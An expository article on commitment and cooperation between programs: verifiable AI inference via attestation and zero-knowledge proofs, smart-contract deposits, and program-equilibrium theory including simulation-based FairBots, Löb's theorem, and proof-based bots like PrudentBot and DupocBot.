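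Attestation identifies the running program but does not show how it will respond to $450. It also does not prevent the shop from changing its prices on another machine. If a marketplace accepted only price changes signed with a key that exists only inside the sealed area, the shop could no longer post a different price by hand, though it could still give discounts through vouchers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

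A cryptographic proof can show, without relying on a chip manufacturer, that a committed model produced a given output. The party running the model, called the prover, first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then rewrites the model's computation as equations between whole numbers, commits to a record of every intermediate value, and encodes the record as polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a check at a random point almost certainly exposes a false record. The protocol derives that point from a hash of what the prover has already committed to, so the prover cannot adjust the record to suit the check. The proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true.

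These proofs were impractical for large models until recently. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles about 110 tokens a second from the same model on a single graphics chip. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main measurements. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents another system from the same month:

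| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion in use per token | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Cost relative to running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
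| Time to check it on one processor core | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead figures use different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with a standard system processing the same text on eight chips, and Solberg compared Sable with his own software for running the model. A 4,096-token proof from Sable costs about 6.4 cents. Solberg puts the chance that a false statement passes at 2^−103 under standard cryptographic assumptions, which is far smaller than the error rate of any replay check. But about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

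FlashProve and Sable both prove statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, whereas companies normally run models with rounded fractions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. Sable's whole-number model matches the original's top choice at 86.3% of positions. An honest provider that wants to prove its replies exactly must therefore run the whole-number version for its customers.

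Song's system instead checks randomly chosen parts of the ordinary computation and allows for rounding. If at least half the computation is bad, each random check misses the problem with probability at most one half, so 105 checks all miss it with probability at most 2^−105. The probability must be this small because the guarantee covers a provider that retries the proof up to 2^64 times. The system makes 105 checks in each of three categories, 315 in all. At this setting, a provider could skip just under half the work on every reply. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 checks and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Song found no false alarms in about 3.8 million tests of honest computation. Proving a reply took 450 seconds, even for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

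Checking samples without zero knowledge is much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then discloses the parts the verifier asks for. An older full proof system took 388 seconds on the comparison model. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) stresses that the provider must commit before it learns which parts the verifier will check.

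The competitor could also use a proof to learn in advance what the program will do at $450. It would send that exact input, and the shop would return the program's answer with a proof. This would rule out an undetectable deviation, but only on that input. The real input might differ in something as small as the date, and a model that picks tokens at random would also need the same seed to give the same answer.

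The shop may also feed the program false information or ignore its answer. Song's guarantee does not cover whether data from outside tools is true, or a provider that keeps changing its random number until it gets a reply it likes. Zhou makes a similar point about chains of agents. If the pricing program relies on a forecast from an unverified program, checking the pricing program shows only that it processed the forecast correctly.

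### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out according to its code, and the depositor cannot take the money back at will.

In one design, the shop pays a deposit, which the contract confiscates if someone proves that the shop broke its promise. The deposit serves as the fine in Schelling's analysis of commitment. If breaking the promise would bring the shop $10,000 and the chance of being caught is one half, the deposit must exceed $20,000. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) found that most working systems relied on monitoring and penalties of this kind. They warn that such systems fail when breaking a commitment occasionally brings an enormous gain, because no affordable deposit covers it. They cite an attack that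 exploited such an imbalance and caused a $20 million loss.

In the other design, the contract carries out the rule itself. It might hold Row's payment and release it only if Column's payment arrives by noon, and otherwise return it. Column can read this short rule and predict its result, and Row cannot override it. However, the contract has no direct way to check events outside it, such as whether a shop gave a customer a voucher. Someone has to report them, and that person may lie or take a bribe.

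A contract can also act on an AI model's output if it can check a proof that the model produced that output. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes ERC-7992, a technical standard for registering models on a blockchain and verifying such proofs. When Sun and colleagues wrote in 2023, proofs could handle networks about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Proof systems in 2026 can handle larger networks, which makes this design more practical.

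### Profiting from other people's commitments

Blockchains provide evidence of how people behave when they can read one another's binding commitments and have money at stake. Sun and colleagues estimate the sums at several million to billions of dollars. A trader's order is a small conditional commitment, such as a promise to buy an asset at any price up to $105. The order becomes final only when a participant called a block producer adds it to the record, and the block producer can read it first.

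Suppose the asset trades at $100. The block producer can buy some first, pushing the price up, let the trader's order go through at close to $105, and then sell at the higher price. Traders call the purchase frontrunning and the sale backrunning. The trader's commitment worked as written, but the block producer could see from its terms how much more the trader would pay.

Auctions have the same weakness. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $70, the winner should pay $70. An auctioneer who can read the bids can add a false bid of $99 and collect $29 more.

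Sun and colleagues connect these cases to research on agents that simulate each other. Block producers can simulate other people's orders as often as they like before choosing their own, but ordinary traders cannot simulate theirs. One-way simulation can therefore support cooperation while still giving most of the gain to the party that simulates. Sun and colleagues also expect agents to compete for the leader's position, for example by flooding the network so that a rival's commitment arrives too late.

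Hashes offer some protection against exploitation. If bidders publish only hashes of their bids and disclose the bids after the auction closes, the auctioneer cannot place a false bid just below the highest one. Bids can stay hidden until then because they do not need to influence anyone beforehand. But a promise to match a competitor's price has to influence the competitor, so whoever makes it must let the competitor read it and accept that others may exploit it.

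### Outside audit

An auditor inspects a system from the inside and reports to people who cannot. For the shop, the auditor could compare the running program with the published hash, test it with prices around $450, and search the accounts for vouchers. Checks on a computation cannot find vouchers, so an audit is the main way to look for such workarounds. The competitor has to trust the auditor's competence and independence, and the findings describe the shop only at the time of the inspection.

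Auditors who see only a system's outputs can establish much less. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that such audits are often not robust to realistic substitutions of one model for another. Many stronger methods need access to the model's internal workings, which commercial services usually do not provide.

Even an auditor with full access may not know whether customers later use the model it examined. Help Net Security lists this among the problems FlashProve could address. The auditor would record the commitment to the weights of the model it examined, and a customer could then check each reply's proof against that commitment.

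## Theory: policies that compare or simulate each other

Suppose Row and Column each commit to matching the other's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even if they can verify each other's policies, these commitments don't determine whether both players cooperate or both defect.

### The regress

Direct simulation can fail because the programs may never halt. Suppose both players submit a program that runs the opponent's program and then makes the same move. Row's program starts a copy of Column's, which starts a copy of Row's, and so on. Each copy needs a move from the next before it can make its own, so neither program ever halts.

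Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered a program that simulates up to N steps of its opponent, copies the opponent's move if the opponent finishes within that limit, and otherwise defects. This works well against a simpler program, because the simpler program's owner does best to make it cooperate. But two programs with the same limit both defect, since each needs more than N steps to simulate N steps of the other. A higher limit helps only until someone submits a program with an even higher one, so Howard concluded that no program would be superior to all others.

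The regress arises only when both programs simulate. If Row publishes the copying program first, Column can reply with a program that simply cooperates, and each gets 2. The problem is how to get the same result when both players choose their programs at the same time.

### Program games

A program game starts from an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs a move, or a probability for each move. The players get the payoffs the ordinary game assigns to those moves. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) coined the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs, one per player, in which no player can gain by submitting a different program. Such a set is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

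The definition requires every program to produce a move. Tennenholtz guaranteed this by using a programming language without loops. Other theorists assign a default move, such as defection, to any program that fails to halt.

Four authors described much the same way for such programs to cooperate. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard found it independently and learned of McAfee's work just before his own article went to press. Ariel Rubinstein presented it in a 1998 book, and Tennenholtz did so in 2004.

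### Cooperating only with an exact copy

One program cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. It compares the two texts without running either, which avoids an endless regress of programs simulating each other. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 0, because the opponent's program then defects. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

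To make the comparison, a program needs access to its own text. It cannot contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy. Howard solved this by writing the program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the other program consists of the quoted passage followed by that passage again in quotation marks. Howard wrote this in 37 lines of BASIC. Tennenholtz avoided the problem by letting each program refer directly to both players' texts.

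Howard also imagined a tournament between five copies of this program and five programs that always defect, in which every program plays every other once. With his payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, each copy scores 13 and each defector scores 9.

Copy-matching is fragile because any difference between the programs makes them defect. Suppose Column adds a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. The two texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 0, although both players meant to cooperate. Extra spaces would have the same effect, as Howard pointed out, and so would rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand may be able to agree on an exact text, but players who write their programs independently are unlikely to choose the same one.

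Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs could then cooperate despite other differences, but their programmers would still have to write that part identically.

### Which outcomes punishment can sustain

Copy-matching also works in other games. The shared program specifies what each player does if all the programs match, and how the others will punish each player for submitting a different program. The harshest punishment holds the player to its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it makes its best reply.

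Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players' strategies could generate, provided that each player gets at least its minimax payoff. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games, in which the threat of punishment in later rounds sustains cooperation. A program game needs only one round because the punishment is written into the code.

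In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's minimax payoff is 0. The programs can therefore sustain mutual cooperation, but also unequal outcomes. Suppose the shared program makes Column always cooperate and Row cooperate only 60% of the time. Row then expects 2.4 and Column 0.8. Column accepts this because any other program would get at most 0. Row could cooperate as little as one third of the time, which would reduce Column's expected payoff to 0.

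In Chicken, the minimax payoff is 1, because a driver whose rival is sure to go straight does best to swerve. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium of the ordinary game, but it becomes one if each driver's program swerves against a copy of itself and goes straight against any other program. As with other threats in Chicken, a driver who could reconsider would not carry this one out. The folk theorem therefore depends on the players being unable to replace or override their programs. It also does not determine which of the many possible equilibria they will reach, which is a bargaining problem.

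Kalai and colleagues proved a broader theorem for two-player games, using abstract "commitment devices" that could stand for programs, lawyers or newspaper advertisements. Their theorem also covers payoffs that require the players to coordinate a random choice. In one of their examples, each player either fights or relinquishes:

| Fight or relinquish | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
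| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Here the players would like to toss one coin to decide who fights, which would give each an expected payoff of 5. If they randomise separately, they sometimes both fight or both relinquish, and each can expect at most 3.125 from an equal division. The devices solve this with a lottery that the players control jointly. For instance, each player could secretly pick heads or tails, with Row fighting if the picks match and Column fighting if they differ. A player who picks at random makes the result fair whatever the other does. The devices are also voluntary, since each player can choose to play the original game without committing.

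The same framework covers the two shops that each promise to undercut the other by $50. Suppose each shop must advertise a posted price and a rule for responding to the rival's posted price, rather than to its final selling price. If both post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information, as long as the arrangement gives nobody a reason to misrepresent what they know. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that disclose private information only under certain conditions. In some of the paper's examples, these devices make efficient outcomes possible where unconditional disclosure does not.

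### Grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed grounded FairBot, a program that simulates its opponent without an infinite regress. It cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability e. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with grounded FairBot's own code as input, and copies the resulting move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's previous move.

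When two grounded FairBots meet, each may simulate the other, which can start a chain of simulations. Each program in the chain has an independent probability e of cooperating without simulating, which ends the chain. The chain reaches n simulations with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one before it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Two grounded FairBots therefore always cooperate for any e > 0.

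The chain contains exactly n simulations with probability e(1 − e)^n, which gives an average of (1 − e)/e. A smaller e means more computation but leaves less for a defector to exploit:

| e | Average number of nested simulations | Expected payoff to an outright defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 2 |

A defector gets 3 when grounded FairBot cooperates outright, which happens with probability e, and 0 when grounded FairBot simulates it first. The defector's expected payoff is therefore 3e, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating as long as e is below 2/3.

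More subtle programs do no better against Grounded FairBot than always cooperating if e is below 2/3. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q. Grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 3 when the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating, so the opponent's expected payoff is 3[e + (1 − e)q] − q = 3e + (2 − 3e)q. When e is below 2/3, this payoff rises with q and is highest, at 2, when the opponent always cooperates. As in the trust game, this assumes that the opponent's program cannot distinguish a simulation from the real game.

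Comments and spaces no longer matter, because grounded FairBot responds only to what the other program does. Oesterheld (2022) states in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that two versions with different values of e form a cooperative equilibrium if neither value exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above 0. He also proved that grounded FairBot cooperates with several programs that look for a proof of the opponent's cooperation. It does not achieve cooperation with a copy-matcher, which defects against any program whose text differs from its own.

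Simulation is also practical for opponents such as large neural networks, about which it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Its drawback is running time. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Daniel Filan said that the long exchange of simulations seemed wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that software that recognised two grounded FairBots could work out that the chain must end in cooperation and skip the simulations.

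The same method can turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs. The program makes the strategy's opening move with probability e, and otherwise simulates the opponent and responds as the strategy would. But it usually has only one simulated move to respond to, so it cannot reproduce strategies that need a longer history, such as "grim trigger", which defects forever after a single defection.

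### More than two players

With three players, a program might simulate both opponents and cooperate only if both do. Each simulation would then start 2(1 − e) more on average. If e is below one half, simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues showed that the probability of halting is then at most e/(1 − e), or about 11% when e is 0.1.

A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where everyone can punish a defector by defecting too, but it fails when the punishment has to target a particular player.

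In one of the paper's examples (names added), Ben and Cara can each either give each of the three players 3 or defect by taking 8 for themselves. Ann can only transfer 3 from Ben to Cara or from Cara to Ben, or do nothing. Ben gains 5 by defecting, so to deter him, Cara must withhold her 3 and Ann must take another 3 from him. But if Ann's program simulates only Cara's and finds that it defects, Ann can't tell whether Cara is defecting unprovoked or punishing Ben, so she doesn't know whom to punish.

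Cooper and colleagues solved this by making all the simulations stop together. Every program reads the same public sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first number below e. If the count is 0, the program makes its opening move. If the count is 3, it simulates all the programs, including itself, on copies of the sequence with the first one, two or three numbers removed. The simulated programs then have counts of 2, 1 and 0, so no chain can be more than three simulations deep. The results form the history of an imaginary repeated game, which Ann's program can use to work out who defected first.

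With a shared sequence, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff, including those that require a joint coin toss. When e is small, the number of simulations grows so quickly that the expected running time is infinite. Storing and reusing the results makes it finite, because most of the simulations are duplicates.

The players must agree on more than they would with the original grounded FairBot. They need the same source of random numbers and the same value of e. Oesterheld told Filan that programs with slightly different values still halt but no longer correspond neatly to a repeated game. The programs also have to punish the use of private random numbers, even for an innocent purpose such as choosing a password, although Oesterheld thought that some games might not require this.

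### What simulation cannot reach without shared randomness

If the programs have only private random numbers, each can feed its own numbers to the programs it simulates. The imaginary histories then differ between programs. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cara this does little harm, because each punishment lowers the defector's payoff by the same amount whether or not the other punisher acts. Full cooperation is still an equilibrium if e is below 1/6.

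Problems arise when the punishers must act together. In another of the paper's examples, three pirates have 30 pieces of gold, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate takes 14 and leaves them nothing. Two pirates can hire a lawyer who enforces a fair split, which gives everyone 9, but one pirate alone cannot afford a lawyer who will stop a defector.

Suppose the first pirate uses a private random number to defect three times in four. The other two simulate her with their own random numbers, so each independently detects a defection at most three quarters of the time. If they respond by hiring a lawyer, both do so at most 9/16 of the time, and she expects at least 10.75 pieces. If they respond by defecting, she expects at least 10.66. Either way she does better than the 10 she would get by cooperating. With a shared random sequence, the other two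 could coordinate their response and deter her.

Some games become easier if the players use different kinds of program. Suppose Alice has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. Sending it doubles it to $6, and Bob can either keep it all or return $4. If Alice's program sent the money whenever a single simulation of Bob's program returned the $4, Bob could raise his expected payoff from $2 to $2.25 by returning it only three quarters of the time. But if her program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return the $4, Bob does best to return it every time. His program does not need to simulate hers, so there is no infinite regress.

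In the earlier loan example, Bob could make his randomising robot barely worth trusting. Here Alice's program commits her to a stricter test.

Even so, Cooper and colleagues proved that programs that learn about one another only by simulation cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. The proof does not cover programs that punish others by refusing to halt. A pirate's program can defect only when its chain of simulations is long, and the others detect this only if their chains are longer. Every pirate would be deterred only if each program were likely to simulate more deeply than the others, which is impossible. Tennenholtz's full folk theorem therefore does not hold for these programs, and nobody has yet determined exactly which outcomes they can sustain.

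### Opponents that always cooperate

Grounded FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Filan regarded this as a serious weakness, since some people submit naive programs and a good program should take advantage of them.

Oesterheld replied that whether to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator depends on who might have written its program. There is no reason to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" painted on it. But a sophisticated player might choose at random from a list of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that exploits the first will be punished if it faces the second. Tit for tat also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, but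 in a repeated game a player can defect once to see whether the opponent reacts, which isn't possible in a program game because there is only one real move.

One remedy is for the program to first check whether its opponent always cooperates without reading its rival's code, and to defect if so. This works only against opponents that the check recognises, and Oesterheld considered it more of a trick than a principled solution.

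Another remedy is to test how the opponent treats a program that always defects. PrudentBot, a proof-based program, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against such a program. This strict version would not cooperate with grounded FairBot, which cooperates with a program that always defects with probability e. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the second condition to require only that the opponent defect against such a program with some minimum probability. PrudentBot and grounded FairBot then cooperate with each other if that minimum is at most 1 − e. If e is 0.1, for example, the minimum can be as high as 90%.

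This is still an indirect test, because the opponent might treat an unconditional defector differently from PrudentBot. Filan wanted a program to test whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. That is hard to define when the opponent can read the code, because a version that defected would be a different program. Oesterheld suggested that the test would be clearer if programs could run one another but not read the code. A program could then simulate its opponent, return "defect" whenever the opponent tried to simulate it, and check whether the opponent still cooperated.

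## Theory: policies that cooperate on proof

A program can search for a mathematical proof of what its opponent will do, rather than simulate the opponent as grounded FairBot does. Two proof-searching programs can cooperate without either taking the other's cooperation on trust.

### Proofs about programs

A formal proof system has axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can check a proof, and it can search for a proof of a given statement by generating every possible text in turn and checking each one. Most work on proof-based programs uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard system for reasoning about whole numbers.

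PA can express statements about programs because a program is a text, and any text can be encoded as a number. "This program cooperates with that one" then becomes a statement about numbers, which PA may be able to prove. Proofs are texts too, so for any statement P in its language, PA can also express "P is provable", which logicians write as □P.

A system is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Mathematicians generally accept that PA is both. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system like PA cannot prove its own consistency, and this limit affects some of the programs below.

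### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) analysed it along with two simpler programs, CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because a short proof shows that CooperateBot will cooperate. It defects against DefectBot because PA is sound and so cannot prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates.

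Soundness also protects FairBot against every other opponent. If FairBot cooperates, PA has proved that the opponent cooperates, so the opponent really does. FairBot therefore never gets a payoff of −1, and no opponent can get more than 2 against it. If two FairBots cooperate with each other, they form a program equilibrium.

But it is not obvious that they cooperate, since each needs a proof that the other will. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty whether two copies of a FairBot with a limited proof search would cooperate. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the searches would fail and both programs would defect. Most of them expected the same regress that arises when two programs simulate each other, here a chain of proofs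 about proofs that no finite proof could contain.

### Löb's theorem

That prediction is wrong because of a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P.

This is surprising because "if P is provable, then P" sounds like a harmless expression of trust in PA, which one might expect PA to prove for every P. In fact, PA can prove it only when it can also prove P itself. Suppose P is "0 = 1". Since P is false, "if P is provable, then P" amounts to saying that P is not provable, and therefore that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1, so Gödel's result is a special case of Löb's.

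The usual proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself, much as Howard's copy-matching program contains a quotation of its own instructions. Call the sentence L, and let it state "if L is provable, then P". Assume that PA proves "if P is provable, then P". The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then P", because that is what L states.
2. PA also proves "L is provable", because PA can express and carry out the check of a proof. Together these give a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
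3. By assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P. This is exactly what L states, so the argument has now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, step 3 gives P.

We can formalize all of this reasoning in PA, so PA proves P. Critch and colleagues compare P to a self-fulfilling prophecy and cite the logician Raymond Smullyan's story of a cure that works only if the patient believes in it.

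### Two FairBots, line by line

Let A be the statement that Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's, and B the statement that Column's cooperates with Row's. Barasz and colleagues give this argument:

1. If A is provable, then B. Column's FairBot will find the proof of A and cooperate.
2. If B is provable, then A, for the same reason.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
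4. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, then A and B.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

PA can prove the first four lines from the programs' code. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, so each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

The proof uses only the fact that each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it doesn't have to work through the regress. No matching argument establishes mutual defection, because FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof that the other program cooperates, and a proof that FairBot defects would not make it defect.

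The argument does not depend on comparing the two programs' texts, as copy-matching does. The FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even use different proof systems, provided that both systems prove everything provable in some common system strong enough for the argument.

Cooperation may also have a simpler proof. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum post, considers a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation would imply the opponent's. The proof that two such programs cooperate does not need the sentence L. But the program is just the original FairBot, as the title of a follow-up post acknowledged in July 2026. If the program finds its proof, it cooperates, and PA can prove that it does. PA can then prove that the opponent cooperates, which is FairBot's test.

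### PrudentBot and the stronger system

Like grounded FairBot, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get the 3 without losing FairBot's cooperation. PrudentBot cooperates only if its opponent passes FairBot's test and there is also a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails this added test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

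| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot's payoff** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot's payoff** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot searches for the proof about DefectBot in a stronger system, PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. Suppose its opponent is FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that no such proof exists. But an inconsistent system proves every statement, including "DefectBot cooperates", so showing that PA has no proof of it would show that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom.

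The point is easy to miss. The forum poster said in a later comment that it became clear only when they worked through the match between a FairBot and DefectBot.

PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot only needs a proof that FairBot cooperates with it. The two then cooperate by the same Löb argument as two FairBots. PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so two PrudentBots cooperate as well.

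To cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, a program has to test its opponent against some third program, such as DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues considered programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. If such a program looks only at how the opponent treats it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot, because both opponents provably cooperate with it and it cannot tell them apart.

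PrudentBot is not the best program against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which does not. Another family of programs behaves like FairBot, but proving that they cooperate takes stronger and stronger systems. Any program of PrudentBot's type that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with some of them. Barasz and colleagues doubted that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, but thought unconditional cooperators were everywhere. Their example was a cold virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, though people feel no obligation to repay it by infecting their friends.

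### Searches with a limit

FairBot and PrudentBot search through proofs of every length, so nobody could run them as defined. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot that searches only proofs of at most k characters. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise.

Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two DupocBots with proof-length limit k cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. PA can prove this implication for all values of k at once. Critch's version of Löb's theorem then implies that, for every k above some threshold, PA has a proof of p(k) short enough for the programs to find.

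The proofs fit within the limit of k characters once k is large enough, because their length grows roughly with the logarithm of k. One general argument covers every k, and applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing that number down. A limit of a billion characters, for example, takes only ten digits to write.

Critch also proved that any two programs with different code and different search limits cooperate if both limits are large enough and each program cooperates whenever there is a proof within its limit that the other will cooperate. Each program's limit includes an allowance that grows with the length of its opponent's code.

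The theorem does not specify how large that is. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with a table of the smallest limits at which two particular programs cooperate in a weak proof system.

Critch's result also relied on assumptions about how efficiently a proof system can check its own proofs. Duclaux and colleagues replaced these assumptions with a proof for one specific system, which they verified in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. AI agents wrote most of their Lean code, which is about 159,000 lines long, including 96,000 for this step.

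### When the friendlier program defects

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's rule: it cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it. Because its proof system is sound, it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. It can be exploited if its limit is too low. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot because even the simple proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that, whereas a limit of a billion would let it find the proof and defect.

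CupodBot gives its opponents the benefit of the doubt, so it seems more likely than DupocBot to cooperate with a copy of itself. Critch and colleagues proved the opposite:

| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Move if it finds no proof** | Defect | Cooperate |
| **Guarantee** | Never cooperates with a defector | Never defects against a cooperator |
| **Two copies with a large limit** | Both cooperate | Both defect |

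The argument is the same for both programs. If "both CupodBots defect" has a short enough proof, both find it and defect. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. Two copies of either program thus make the move it plays when it finds a proof, rather than its default move.

Critch and colleagues warn that companies or other institutions that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection may stop cooperating once they open their procedures to each other. They advise institutions that expect to become more transparent to first adopt rules like DupocBot's. This lesson is an analogy and does not follow from the theorem, since an institution's staff do not search systematically through formal proofs. Barasz and colleagues were more cautious, writing that it would not be straightforward to apply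 their results to governments and corporations.

CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Critch and colleagues proved that two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other, although this rule might seem to leave each waiting for the other. They also proved that CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot.

A related program, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues showed that DIMCID defects against every program when its limit is large enough, correcting the paper's claim that it cooperates with CooperateBot. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", which would make DIMCID defect, so its defection is self-fulfilling whatever the opponent does.

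### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. Löb's theorem does not help, because neither program's move makes the other's self-fulfilling.

Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, which suggests an argument from symmetry. The obstacle was that the proof system might treat the two words differently. For example, if it encodes "cooperate" as 0 and "defect" as 1, a proof about one may be longer than the corresponding proof about the other, and only one may fit within the limit.

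Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by building a proof system that treats the two moves identically. Its axioms specify that one move is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which. Swapping the moves throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A search for a proof of a statement therefore succeeds exactly when a search for a proof of the statement with the moves swapped does.

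Now suppose DupocBot cooperates against CupodBot. Swapping cooperation and defection turns each program into the other, so the match is the same except that the programs have traded places. The program that cooperated is now CupodBot, and it defects. CupodBot must therefore defect whenever DupocBot cooperates, and by the same reasoning it cooperates whenever DupocBot defects.

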